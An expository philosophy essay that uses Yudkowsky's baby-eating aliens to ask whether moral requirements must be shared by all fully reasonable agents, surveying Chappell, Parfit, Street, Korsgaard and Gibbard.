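# Whether baby-eating aliens are unreasonable, and whether morality must answer to them

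## The question and the exchange that raised it

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgments are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Beyond the ethical question of whether lying is wrong, metaethicists ask what sort of fact its wrongness would be and for whom it would hold. One old dispute in the field is about whom morality applies to. Immanuel Kant and many philosophers since have thought that moral requirements apply to every being capable of reasoning, whatever that being wants. Others, in a tradition that goes back to David Hume, think that reason alone cannot determine what anyone should want, so morality rests on concerns that some perfectly good reasoner might lack.

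Disagreement has served as evidence in such disputes since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. But people who disagree are often ignorant of some fact, confused, or protecting an interest, and a defender of universal morality can attribute the disagreement to any of these. A cleaner test needs beings who know the facts, reason well, and still want something that strikes us as monstrous, and philosophers and novelists invent such beings because nobody has met any.

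### The Babyeaters

One such invention comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. His *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) describes a human starship's first contact with tall, crystalline, insect-like creatures who eat nearly all of their own children. A parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom one survives. The humans call the creatures Babyeaters, but the children they eat have full-sized brains in small bodies. They can talk, and they protest while the adults eat them.

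The story gives this an evolutionary history. The Babyeaters' ancestors spawned hundreds of young at a time, as many fish do, and began a kind of farming when they were about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Adults formed tribes and kept their young in a shared pen. Each parent gained by adding more children, but the tribe could not feed them all, and tribes that culled the young raised more of them in the end. So the tribes enforced the culling, and treated any parent who hid a child or was lenient with its own as a traitor. Friendship, honour and loyalty later evolved from the emotions that had led the tribes to enforce the killing. The aliens' word for "good" means to eat children, and they write "wrong" and "mercy" with the same symbol.

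This history explains why the Babyeaters have the value, but they hold it because they regard the winnowing itself as good. Once they had advanced technology, they could have solved the problem of food by altering themselves to bear fewer children, and they chose not to. They are also intelligent. They have starships, science and a theory of probability, and they have lived in peace with one another since they accepted that a large group can make a reasonable mistake from too little data (after one last war, in which the users of science killed everybody else). When a member of the human crew wonders whether someone could convince them that they are wrong, the officer who guards the crew's sanity gently doubts that it works that way.

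Yudkowsky admitted to readers that he came up with the aliens' evolutionary history only after deciding that the plot needed them to eat babies, though he also pointed to a laboratory case in which selection between groups had produced cannibalism. One reader objected that the custom should never have become established, because parents who fed only their own young would do better than the rest, and so would their tribes. The objection may well be right as biology, but the philosophical use of the case requires only that a mind with such a desire be possible, not that it be likely to evolve. The puzzle also doesn't depend on the story's second alien species, the Superhappies, or on its alternative endings.

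### The exchange on LessWrong

The introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* presents the story as illustrating some points in naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain morality without appealing to anything beyond the natural world. Yudkowsky had set out his own such theory in a series of essays the year before, and the philosopher Richard Chappell had objected to it. Yudkowsky replied in an essay dated 10 August 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, a later notice on the discussion site LessWrong. In the comments that followed, Chappell wrote that standards common to all fully reasonable agents are essential to the concept of morality.

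The sentence came up again in 2011, when readers of LessWrong were trying to work out what Yudkowsky's theory was. Chappell offered them a summary, in which "right" names a particular collection of goods and the speaker's deepest values determine which goods belong to it. He thought the theory was mistaken because it leaves no room for people to disagree about what is fundamentally right, makes each speaker infallible about whether his own fundamental values are the right ones, and lets people's preferences help determine what "right" refers to, when they should have no part in it.

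A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had already dealt with these objections, and that Chappell's case really relied on the old sentence about fully reasonable agents. The commenter granted that we would want morality to have this property and that people naturally assume it does, but questioned whether it is the central property. The commenter also asked whether morality would be dead if nothing resembling it had the property, or whether that would just be a human way of reacting to the news. The commenter suspected that people make the assumption because believing one's moral feelings to be universal is an advantage in argument, and we descend from the people who won arguments about tribal politics. Even if only sane humans share a set of moral standards, moral argument would still work among humans as one would like it to work among all intelligent beings, and the commenter thought that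 was good enough. The commenter saw no reason to give baby-eating aliens in another universe "veto powers" over our moral intuitions.

A veto, in this sense, is the power to defeat a moral claim merely by being reasonable and not accepting it. The Babyeaters could use it without giving any argument for eating children. They might not even need to exist, because if "all fully reasonable agents" includes possible agents as well as actual ones, an imagined alien would have the same veto. And since it is easy to imagine an alien who lacks any given moral standard, the veto would threaten far more than the prohibition on eating babies.

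Chappell replied that his view gives no such power to anyone, because we can instead regard the aliens as unreasonable for desiring, as an end in itself, that babies be eaten. He offered a weaker and a stronger version of this claim. On the weaker version, there is no reason to desire this outcome, since nothing about it is desirable in itself. On the stronger version, the outcome is undesirable in itself, and desiring it is contrary to reason. Only the stronger version implies that the aliens are making a mistake, since a passion for collecting bottle tops may have nothing to be said for it and still not be a mistake. Chappell conceded that this requires a notion of reason that does more than fit means to ends. When the commenter asked whether he was predicting alien behaviour or just redefining a word, he answered that he was doing neither, but making a substantive claim about which things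 are reasonable.

### The terms of the dispute

An *intrinsic desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Most people who want to hear a favourite song want this intrinsically, but they want headphones as a means to hearing it. The Babyeaters' desire is intrinsic, so showing them a better method of population control would not remove it.

*Instrumental reason* is the capacity to choose effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. A commuter who sets an alarm to catch the early train exercises it, and so does a burglar who finds out when the owners are on holiday. *Coherence* is consistency among an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, whatever their content. Someone who intends to spend all of Saturday in Leeds and all of the same day in Lisbon lacks it. One can point out either kind of failure without judging whether what the agent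 wants is worth wanting.

*Substantive reason* is a standard that also judges ends, so that some intrinsic desires are contrary to reason. A man might want to burn his hand on the stove for its own sake, not for a dare or to prove his courage. If he goes about it efficiently and none of his other desires conflicts with it, he passes the other tests, so anyone who still calls him irrational is applying a substantive standard.

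A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of wanting or doing something, whether or not it moves the agent. Thin ice is a reason to stay off a pond, even for a skater who ignores the warning sign. Chappell's stronger claim is that the Babyeaters have a normative reason not to want their children eaten, even though nothing in their psychology responds to it. Philosophers who tie all normative reasons to what an agent already wants, or would want after clear and informed reflection, will ask what could give the Babyeaters such a reason.

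The whole exchange depends on the phrase *fully reasonable agent*. It means an agent with no failure of reason, but the parties differ on what that requires. If it requires only coherence and full information, there seems to be no obstacle to a fully reasonable Babyeater, since the aliens may well still want to eat children after we fill the gaps in their knowledge and remove any inconsistencies. If it also requires having no desires that are contrary to reason, we have to ask whether the desire to eat children is itself contrary to reason.

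### Four claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes down to four claims, each of which has some appeal when taken alone:

1. Moral requirements are standards that all fully reasonable agents share.
2. The Babyeaters are fully reasonable.
3. The Babyeaters do not share the standard against eating babies.
4. Eating babies is wrong.

If eating babies is wrong (claim 4), then there is a moral requirement against it. By claim 1, every fully reasonable agent shares that requirement. By claim 2, the Babyeaters are fully reasonable, so they share it. But by claim 3, they do not. At least one of the four claims must therefore be false. The veto is the same reasoning in reverse, since the first three claims together imply that eating babies is not wrong.

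Claim 1 could be read as saying both that all fully reasonable agents accept whatever morality requires and that whatever they all accept is a moral requirement. The argument relies only on the first part. The second would make the truths of arithmetic moral requirements, since all fully reasonable agents accept them.

The contradiction also depends on how two expressions are read. "Fully reasonable" has to mean the same thing in claims 1 and 2. If it excludes agents with bad ends in claim 1 but means only "coherent and well informed" in claim 2, the four claims are consistent, because the Babyeaters need not be among the agents whose agreement counts. "Share" has to mean "accept". If claim 1 meant only that moral standards apply to every fully reasonable agent, the aliens' refusal would be no obstacle to morality, just as a speed limit applies to a motorist who has never agreed to it.

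Any three of the claims can be true together, so it is enough to give up one.

- Chappell gives up claim 2, because he counts the desire to eat babies as itself a failure of reason.
- Kantians, and others who derive morality from what it is to be a rational agent at all, usually give up claim 2 as well, but they locate the failure in a conflict between the aliens' desire and commitments that the aliens already have as agents.
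- Humeans, who think that no intrinsic desire is contrary to reason, keep claims 2 and 3 and must therefore give up either claim 1 or claim 4.
- Yudkowsky, and the commenter who raised the veto, give up claim 1 and call eating babies wrong by standards that humans have and Babyeaters do not.
- Finlay, in *The Error in the Error Theory*, also parts with claim 1, since on his account moral concepts apply relationally and claim no absolute authority.
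- Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce give up claim 4, because they think that moral judgments presuppose an absolute authority which nothing has.

Fewer people reject claim 3, since denying it comes close to changing the story. A Kantian could deny it by counting a commitment that the aliens have never acknowledged as a standard they share. Chappell was willing to accept serious consequences to keep claim 1. When another participant in the 2011 discussion asked what he would tell someone who doubts that objective morality exists, he advised becoming an error theorist, which means concluding that there is no morality rather than that morality exists but isn't objective.

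## The view that wanting to eat babies is contrary to reason

Chappell can block the veto only if claim 2 is false. To show that it is, he needs a case in which a coherent agent who knows the relevant facts and pursues its ends efficiently still has a desire that is contrary to reason. One clear case would refute the Humean principle that no intrinsic desire is contrary to reason. It would not show that the Babyeaters are unreasonable, but it would rule out the simplest argument that they are not.

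The best-known attempts to supply such a case come from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British moral philosopher whose work Chappell surveyed in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021). Parfit wanted to know why anyone has a reason to want anything, and did not have aliens in mind.

### Reasons that come from the thing wanted

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes whether someone has a reason to want or do something, which depends on the facts, from whether wanting or doing it is rational, which depends on the person's beliefs. In his example, a man wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire and jumps into the canal. He had no reason to jump, because there was no fire, but given what he believed, jumping may have been rational. Once someone knows all the relevant facts, the two questions have the same answer. The Babyeaters know what happens to a child when adults eat it, so in their case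 we can mostly treat the questions as one.

Subjectivism about reasons, or the desire-based theory, holds that all of a person's reasons depend on what they want now or would want after informed deliberation. On a value-based theory, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving. Parfit held a strong version, on which no reasons come from desires. On his view, if a neighbour has fallen on the stairs, your reason to help is that she is hurt and can't get up. The same fact is a reason to want to help her. Any desire you have to help is a response to that reason, not part of it, and you would have the reason even without the desire. Parfit called reasons of this sort *object-given*, because they come from the object of the desire. *Subject-given* reasons, if there were any, would come from the state of the person who has the desire.

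Parfit thought subjectivism was still popular for two reasons. Most of what people want is in some way worth having, so the two theories usually recommend the same acts. Fulfilling a desire also tends to bring pleasure, and frustrating it distress, and these do give reasons. An alien whom we kept from the winnowing would presumably be miserable, and on Parfit's view its misery counts in the Babyeaters' favor. But the desire itself adds no reason, however strong it is and however many aliens have it. If reasons are object-given, the facts about what happens to the children are reasons not to want the eating, for the aliens as much as for us.

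Parfit thought that the two theories differ more deeply over reasons for having desires than over reasons for acting. A subjectivist can ask whether an act serves what an agent ultimately wants, but not whether the agent has reason to want it. Chappell finds this puzzling, because he doesn't see why anyone would have a reason to pursue an end that there is no reason to want. He thinks "If you want X, do Y" makes Y important only if X is important, and he compares a theory made up entirely of such conditionals to an irrigation system with no water in it. Subjectivists will answer that wanting an end is what makes it important.

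### The agony argument

Nobody who believes that all reasons come from desires will change his mind on hearing about alien children. Parfit therefore chose an example closer to home, a person's own future pain. His agony argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), goes roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid, and to try to avoid, all future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person has this reason only if avoiding the agony would serve some desire that he has now, or would have now after informed deliberation.
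3. There could be a person who has no such desire and would not acquire one by deliberating.
4. If subjectivism is true, that person has no reason to want to avoid, or to try to avoid, his future agony (from 2 and 3).
5. So subjectivism is false (from 1 and 4).

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, found three arguments against subjectivism in a draft of the book, of which Parfit called only this one decisive. Sobel, himself a subjectivist, explains why pain makes a better example than morality. Many subjectivists are content to say that a person who cares nothing for morality has no reason to be moral, but they find it much harder to say that future agony gives reasons only to people who mind it in advance.

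Parfit thought that the bad thing about agony is being in the state of having a sensation that one intensely dislikes, and that we have reason to want to avoid being in that state. He did not think that the sensation is bad in itself, or that anyone has a reason to like or dislike a sensation. He made a similar allowance for tastes, writing in 1984 that a person who wants to eat something because of its flavour is not irrational, even if the flavour disgusts everybody else. This allowance does not cover the Babyeaters, because they do not eat their children for the flavour. They think that the winnowing is good, and a Babyeater with no sense of taste could think so too.

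Some subjectivists reject the first premise. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2019) describes a young mountaineer who leaps from rock to rock without a rope and doesn't care that a fall might put him in a wheelchair. On the most common subjectivist view, he has no reason to be careful unless something he cares about now gives him one. Shemmer thinks ordinary opinion is more mixed than either side admits, since we only sometimes treat a future pain as a reason now, and we don't regard everyone who differs from us on this as irrational.

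Sobel accepts the first premise and attacks the second. He argues that disliking a sensation is, or at least may be, a kind of desire, so a person in agony has a desire-based reason to end it. He then adds his Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Subjectivists already accept that people should take the means to their ends whether or not they care about being efficient. Sobel thinks his principle is of the same kind, because it creates no new concerns and only requires us to serve the ones we will have.

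Shemmer regards this defence as circular, because the dispute was about whether later concerns count now. He imagines that his future self will lose all intellectual interests and live only to accumulate money, and he asks whether he must start working for that man's success today. Chappell objects that the principle provides at most a reason to *act* to avoid agony, whereas the first premise says that we also have a reason to *want* to avoid it. He adds that if someone's future self had an equally strong desire to be in agony without enjoying it, or to count blades of grass, the principle would give that desire the same standing.

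Parfit used "subjectivism" for theories on which only an agent's present desires and motives, actual or hypothetical, give reasons. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) says that a theory on which we have reason to serve our future desires, whether or not we now care about them, is really an objective theory of reasons combined with a desire-based account of what makes a life go well. Sobel thinks Parfit defined subjectivism too narrowly. For the Babyeaters, how the theory is classified matters less than the scope of its principle. The principle transfers reasons from one time to another only within a single life, and an adult Babyeater will never suffer what the children suffer. A subjectivist who follows Sobel can therefore hold that each alien has a reason to avoid its own agony but none to avoid the children's.

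### Future Tuesday Indifference

The agony argument is about what people have reason to want. Parfit had used a stranger example earlier, in 1984, to show that a pattern of desire can be irrational. He described a hedonist who cares about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would, but he never minds in advance. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows how much the Tuesday operation will hurt, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a conventional calendar.

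Parfit wrote, "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational." The man has made no factual error, and his plans serve his preferences, so if he is irrational, it must be because of what he prefers.

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that all reasons depend on an agent's own values, replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She asked readers to imagine the man in detail, and thought that he would then look less obviously irrational. Chappell's response, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes two ways Street filled in the story.

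In one version of Parfit's case, the man's preferences flip at midnight. On other days he willingly schedules suffering for Tuesdays, such as an operation, but when Tuesday comes he regrets it and tries to get out of it. Chappell agrees that this confuses the case. It is almost as if a different agent took over the body once a week, so what bothers us may be that one agent is making another suffer against his will. That would be a moral complaint, and it would not show that anyone's preferences are irrational. Still, this version is the closest to Parfit's own description, in which the man cares about his suffering in the normal way on Tuesday itself.

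Street's other version features a man called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he is having it. Perhaps, because of a bizarre evolutionary history, his psychology changes in a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels the sensation but stays calm, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals, and does not really suffer. Indy seems quite sane. Chappell answers that he is also no longer the right kind of example, because his indifference is a response to how the pain affects him rather than to what day it is. Everyone would rather have pains when they don't cause suffering, and for Indy those times happen to be Tuesdays. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday.

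To remove this complication, Chappell proposes a third version in which the man's psychology is the same on every day of the week and his preference is about Tuesday as such. If he wrongly believes that it is some other day, pain feels as agonising to him as it ever does. Chappell then offers a choice:

- We wait until Tuesday and connect the man to a machine that gives him the complete experience of intense suffering. If necessary, we first make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
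- We wait until Wednesday and use the machine to give him moderate suffering.

A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will, by definition, choose the intense suffering on Tuesday. If Indy does this, he accepts intense suffering that he will feel in full, and he no longer looks sensible. If he chooses Wednesday instead, he is being sensible, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

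Indy's case does not show that the preference is reasonable, but the forced choice does not show that it is incoherent. Someone could take the Tuesday option with full knowledge, stick to it, and violate no standard that he accepts. Chappell says only that genuine Future Tuesday Indifference seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. Most readers probably share this intuition, but a subjectivist who doesn't has not contradicted himself.

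Other subjectivists could explain why the man is irrational without judging his ends, by saying that reason requires us to treat like cases alike. If pain is worth avoiding on six days of the week and feels the same on the seventh, someone who avoids it on the six should avoid it on the seventh too. Chappell calls this a structural requirement, meaning that it rules out certain combinations of desires but no single desire on its own. He replies that the man could satisfy it by ceasing to care about future agony on any day. The man would then draw no arbitrary line, but he would be worse off and, Chappell thinks, more consistently irrational, because being reasonable requires responding to pain as it deserves.

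This step matters more for the Babyeaters than the point about Tuesdays, because their desires seem quite consistent. The line they draw between adults, with whom they live in peace, and children, who can also talk and think, may be arbitrary. But a species willing to eat its members at any age would avoid that arbitrariness, and no one would consider it an improvement. So if the Babyeaters' desire is contrary to reason, it must be because of what they desire.

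### From one's own pain to someone else's

The man with the Tuesday preference harms only himself. Parfit also imagined a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about people farther away. He called this pattern of concern irrational, because being more or less than a mile away is not a difference that could matter. But he added that a person with no concern for others at all, though deplorable, may not be irrational. In 1984 he said that whether reason requires us to care about other people's needs was a controversial question, and that his theory of rationality left it open.

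Parfit's argument against rational egoism, the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself, helps to get from reasons to avoid our own pain to reasons to care about other people's. As Chappell presents it, an egoist thinks it is irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much greater one later just because it comes sooner. Asked why, he may well say that pain matters because of how it feels, and that it feels just as bad whenever it comes. But it also feels just as bad whoever has it. The egoist's defence of prudence therefore supports concern for other people too, and he must either accept this or stop calling imprudence irrational. A subjectivist is happy to stop, but someone who has accepted the agony argument cannot, because he already believes that agony gives reasons to people who don't care about it. He could still insist that each pain gives a reason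 only to the person who will feel it, but he would have to justify this by something other than how the pain feels.

In one respect the Babyeaters are easier to criticise than the egoist, because they want the practice that causes others pain, while he is only indifferent to that pain. Parfit thought it irrational to desire something that is in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. These are close to Chappell's weaker and stronger claims about the aliens. A person could think it is not irrational to ignore strangers but is irrational to want their suffering for its own sake.

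But the Babyeaters want the winnowing, and the suffering may be incidental to it. If they gave each child an anaesthetic first, the agony argument would no longer apply, and the objection would have to rest on the lives the children lose. Chappell's list of things that may be objectively good includes happiness, achievement, friendship and loving relationships, and a child who is eaten will have little of any of them. That seems a good enough reason to object, but it requires defending several claims about value, and many people who are sure that agony is bad will be less sure of these claims.

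The Babyeaters could also grant that the suffering and deaths count against the practice but maintain that its goodness outweighs them. Chappell allows that a reason to avoid pain can be outweighed, for instance when the pain brings a large enough benefit. To call the aliens' desire contrary to reason, one has to say that the winnowing has nothing good about it, or not nearly enough. Parfit's examples allow for that judgment but don't establish it, so one eventually has to decide whether what the aliens want is worth wanting.

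"Irrational" may be the wrong word for creatures who have starships and a theory of probability. T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, would reserve it for people whose attitudes conflict with their own judgments, such as a man who concludes that he has every reason to see a doctor but still doesn't intend to go. Someone who fails to notice a reason, or who weighs it badly, is open to rational criticism without being irrational in this sense. Parfit used the word more broadly, to mean only that someone is open to rational criticism. On Scanlon's usage the Babyeaters are probably not irrational, since they judge the winnowing to be good and want it accordingly. They could still be wrong about what they have reason to want, and that is enough to make claim 2 false, because failing to respond to a decisive reason is also a failure of reason.

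### Reasonableness as a primitive notion

Chappell, like Parfit, starts from a concept that he does not define. Parfit thought that we can explain what a reason is only by using phrases that mean the same thing, such as "counts in favour of", and he compared the concept in this respect with those of time and necessity. When Chappell discussed Yudkowsky's theory in 2008, he likewise took reasonableness as primitive. He hypothesised that being fully reasonable involves accepting certain moral norms, but he did not claim to know exactly which ones. He said they are probably not the norms he himself holds, since he is presumably not fully reasonable.

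His critics on LessWrong suspected a trick. In 2011 the commenter asked whether he was predicting alien behaviour or redefining a word, and either answer is a problem for him. If he was making a prediction, he needed evidence, and there is none that the aliens will refuse deals that would benefit both sides or make choices that are bad by their own criteria. If he was redefining "reasonable" to include our fundamental moral standards, it is trivially true that all fully reasonable agents share them, and a trivial truth cannot be an objection to Yudkowsky's theory or any other.

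Chappell's answer that he was doing neither can be right only if people can sensibly dispute some questions that observation could not settle. He suggested that anyone who can't make sense of such a question may have fallen victim to scientism, by which he meant roughly the assumption that every real question is empirical.

The remark about scientism won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree, but the argument over Future Tuesday Indifference supports his main point. Chappell and Street can agree on everything the man believes, feels and will do, and still disagree about whether he is irrational. Neither settles that disagreement by consulting a definition. The critic may say that no fact makes either of them right, but this is a different objection from the charge of redefinition, and it would apply equally to Street.

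Parfit himself accused subjectivists of redefinition. Suppose a subjectivist says that nobody who thought clearly would want agony for its own sake. If he means that we shouldn't count such a person as thinking clearly, his claim is true by definition, and he had to decide which desires are irrational before he could write the definition. In 2017, Parfit warned of a similar danger in saying that we have a reason to do whatever we would be motivated to do after informed and rational deliberation. If that is also what "having a reason" *means*, the claim is only that we would be motivated to do what we would be motivated to do.

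Chappell's reply has a drawback. If we have to judge the winnowing before we can tell whether the aliens are reasonable, claim 1 cannot help us find out what is wrong. We could not learn what morality requires by asking the fully reasonable agents, because we would need some of the answers to know whom to ask. Claim 1 still has content, because it rules out a villain who makes no mistake about what there is reason to want, and many people believe that such villains are possible. Parfit's 1984 remark about the deplorable but perhaps not irrational man would be false if claim 1 were true and morality required us to care about others.

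An objector had raised a related worry in 2008. He imagined a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many pencils as possible and that understands human ethics and philosophy better than any human does. If Chappell's account of reasonableness excludes this machine, he argued, then morality is common only to agents who are reasonable in Chappell's sense. He asked why anyone should prefer that sense to another, except because it belongs to Chappell, or to his culture or species. To him, the account seemed designed to get the right result.

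Chappell replied that he had not drawn any boundaries, since he had offered no definition, and that he wanted the norms of reason to be as little ad hoc as possible. He said that the objector's words "superintelligent" and "understanding" are terms of praise for good thinking. He doubted that they apply to an agent whose only skills are choosing means to its ends and revising its beliefs by the rules of probability, since such an agent might start from absurd prior beliefs. Asked in effect what makes an agent reasonable, he said that there are brute facts about this which nobody can analyse further, and that every theory has to stop explaining at some point.

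Chappell's admission that he may not satisfy the norms himself answers one version of the charge. If "reasonable" meant "agrees with Chappell", he could not doubt that he was reasonable. The charge is also weaker against some norms than others. A rule of reason that mentioned human babies would look rigged, but the statement that great suffering is not worth wanting for its own sake does not refer to humans or any other species. Chappell's appeal to brute facts is less satisfying, because a Babyeater may appeal to different brute facts, and we would have no way to choose between them on that basis.

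As a test case, a participant in 2011 imagined building an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers, except the 137th, on the Moon in mile-high digits. (Each Fibonacci number after the first two is the sum of the two before it.) We tell the agent that the omission is arbitrary and that it should change its desires. It ignores us, because listening to us is unlikely to get more digits onto the Moon. On LessWrong, "rational" usually means maximising expected utility, that is, choosing the act whose possible results, weighted by probability, best satisfy the agent's preferences. By that measure, the agent is right to ignore us. If Chappell meant something else by "rational", the participant wanted to know what it was and what use it could be.

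Chappell answered that he meant "irrational" in the ordinary sense, as a distinctive kind of criticism, close to calling a decision crazy, foolish or unwise. "Maximising expected utility" only describes what an agent does, and we can still ask whether what any such agent is doing makes sense. Chappell said he could not help someone who never has thoughts of this kind.

That is abrupt, and it does little to help someone who sincerely wants to know what the word adds. But a criticism can be correct even if it doesn't move its target, so the agent's indifference is no evidence against Chappell. He had said in the same discussion that different agents will obviously not all come to share our values, and that some intelligent agents may have no concept of a reason.

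Parfit would probably not have thought the desire of the agent on the Moon contrary to reason. He discussed Thomas Nagel's example of someone who, for no reason at all, wants there to be parsley on the moon, and he called this an excellent whim. Wanting a row of enormous numbers with one missing may be a whim of the same sort. It hurts nobody, and at worst there is nothing to be said for it, as with the bottle tops. So a believer in substantive reason can decline to condemn this agent and still condemn the Babyeaters, because he thinks what they want is worth avoiding.

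A Babyeater philosopher could adopt Chappell's theory unchanged, take reasonableness as primitive, and propose that the desire to spare children is contrary to reason. Chappell allows for this. He thinks that two agents could know everything about their own and each other's desires, disagree completely about what they have reason to want, and share only the aspiration to get it right by a standard that neither of them made. At least one of them would be mistaken. If it were the Babyeater, it would have failed by a standard that nothing else in its mind has to support, and it might never find this out.

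## The view that every rational agent is committed to morality

Kantians also reject claim 2, but they hope to avoid Chappell's appeal to brute facts. They try to show that nobody can act without accepting a standard that the aliens violate. If they are right, a human could in principle lead a Babyeater to the conclusion from premises it cannot deny. Philosophers call this strategy *constitutivism*, because it derives reasons from what constitutes action or agency.

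House-building shows roughly how such a standard could work. A house is for shelter, so a builder whose roof lets in the rain has still built a house, but has built it badly by a standard that comes with building houses. Constitutivists think that acting comes with a standard too, and that someone can fall short of it and still be acting. They need to allow for this, because the Babyeaters obviously do act.

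### Korsgaard's argument

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). She begins with the fact that people can think about their own desires. A person who feels a strong urge can step back and ask whether it is really a reason to act, and as long as she is asking, she cannot simply go ahead. From there the argument goes roughly as follows:

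1. A reflective being cannot act on a desire without endorsing it as a reason.
2. To endorse some desires and reject others, it needs a principle, which it gets from its *practical identity*. This is a description under which it values itself and finds its life worth living, such as being someone's friend or belonging to a religion.
3. It needs a practical identity only because it is a reflective being, which cannot act without reasons. So if it takes any such identity seriously, it must also value being a creature of this kind. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's own humanity.
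4. Reasons are public, so one reflective being can give another a reason directly, just as one speaker can make another think of something by mentioning it.
5. It must therefore value the humanity of others too, and treat their objections as reasons.

"Humanity" here means the capacity to reflect and act for reasons, so an alien child who can talk and think has it.

The first two steps apply easily to the Babyeaters. Korsgaard says that alien scientists would share our most general normative concepts, since anyone who does science has asked what to believe. A Babyeater's practical identity is presumably being a loyal member of its tribe. On Korsgaard's account, a person's obligations come from what their identity forbids, and the Babyeaters' ancestors treated leniency towards one's own child as treason. So at this stage the alien seems to have an obligation to eat its young.

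Korsgaard admits that some relativism remains at this point. She separates the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles we could will as laws, from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. The categorical imperative binds every agent, but it does not settle whom the law must cover. An egoist can satisfy it with a law about his own interests, and a Babyeater with a law for the adults of the tribe. Korsgaard needs the last three steps to extend the law to the children.

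She supports the third step with an example about communitarians, who think that people are essentially members of particular communities. Someone who argues that human lives are meaningless without such ties is speaking on behalf of all human beings, not only as a member of his own community. A Babyeater philosopher might likewise defend the winnowing by arguing that no Babyeater's life has meaning without it. He would then be treating the needs of reflective beings as important, and the children are reflective beings.

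But the aliens in the story would not defend the winnowing in this way, because they regard it as good in itself. Korsgaard, following Kant, holds that things are important because they are important to us, and infers that we must take ourselves to be important. Parfit would reject this, since he thought that reasons come from the thing wanted, and a Babyeater could reject it for the same reason. Korsgaard replies that people believe in such independent values only because they are already confident that morality's claims on them are justified. This is a fair complaint against an alien who appeals to the objective goodness of the winnowing, but it counts equally against Chappell. And even if there are no independent values, Korsgaard's inference is doubtful, since a man who takes up sailing because he needs a hobby may come to love it without caring about being the kind of creature that needs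 hobbies.

Most critics attack the fourth step on behalf of an egoist, who grants that your humanity gives you reasons but denies that it gives him any. Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone won't refute him. She turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could not be a language only one person could ever understand. A word has a meaning only if someone could use it wrongly, and nobody could misuse a word that was correct whenever the speaker felt like saying it. Korsgaard thinks reasons are public in the same way. If someone calls your name and you walk on, you are ignoring her, and you will probably feel that you owe her an excuse. Suppose a stranger you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. Korsgaard thinks that by understanding the question, you have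 already acknowledged that the stranger is someone, just as you are.

This is close to what happens in the story, where the children protest while the adults eat them. The Babyeaters are not egoists either. They have friendship and honour, and presumably the adults treat one another's objections as reasons, so they would have to explain why children's objections don't count. An adult might say that it would not have resented being eaten, because it thinks that would have been right. It might also say that one can understand an objection without having a reason to give way to it. For example, a poker player knows that his opponent would like to see his cards, but this gives him no reason to show them.

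A Babyeater could even accept all five steps. Korsgaard allows that someone who has been given a reason may decide, rightly or wrongly, that her own reasons outweigh it. She also says that moral laws need not always override those that come from a particular identity, and she offers no account of how to settle such conflicts. So the alien could admit that the child's plea is a reason to stop, but insist that loyalty to the tribe is a stronger reason to go on. Kantians would answer that eating someone is about as clear a failure to value her humanity as there could be. I think most readers would agree, but showing that this failure must always be decisive takes a further argument.

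### The ideally coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), the American philosopher Allan Gibbard answered Korsgaard's lectures with a counterexample, an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula aims only to maximise the suffering of others, and everything else he believes and plans fits that aim. If he is possible, an agent can be fully coherent and have no commitment to morality.

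The example is a bigger problem for Korsgaard than for Chappell, who can admit that Caligula is coherent and still call him unreasonable. Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* that Korsgaard makes all truths about reasons depend on the agent's own point of view, but thinks that certain moral judgments are true from every possible point of view. One coherent Caligula would refute this. Sharon Street, who defended Future Tuesday Indifference, thinks that he is possible and that he would have conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

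Kantians can reply that Caligula has not reflected enough. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends Korsgaard this way against a similar example from G. A. Cohen, a Mafioso whose practical identity seems to oblige him to commit crimes. The Mafioso, with his code of honour, resembles the Babyeaters more than Caligula does. Korsgaard's own example of a lawyer considering a secret injustice shows what further reflection might involve. The lawyer decides that her disapproval is no reason to refrain, because although injustice is usually harmful, this act will be useful. Korsgaard asks why she stops there, since she could also ask whether usefulness is a reason. Caligula can likewise ask whether his wish to see people suffer is a reason. If he says it is, because it is what he wants, he seems to be assuming that beings who want things matter, and his victims want things too.

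Caligula could answer that what he wants counts because *he* wants it, and that what other people want is their concern. This is the egoist's position, and Korsgaard can exclude it only if she is right that reasons are public. She thinks a cry of pain means there is a reason to change the sufferer's condition. Caligula has to understand his victims' cries to enjoy them, but it doesn't follow that he must take them as reasons to stop.

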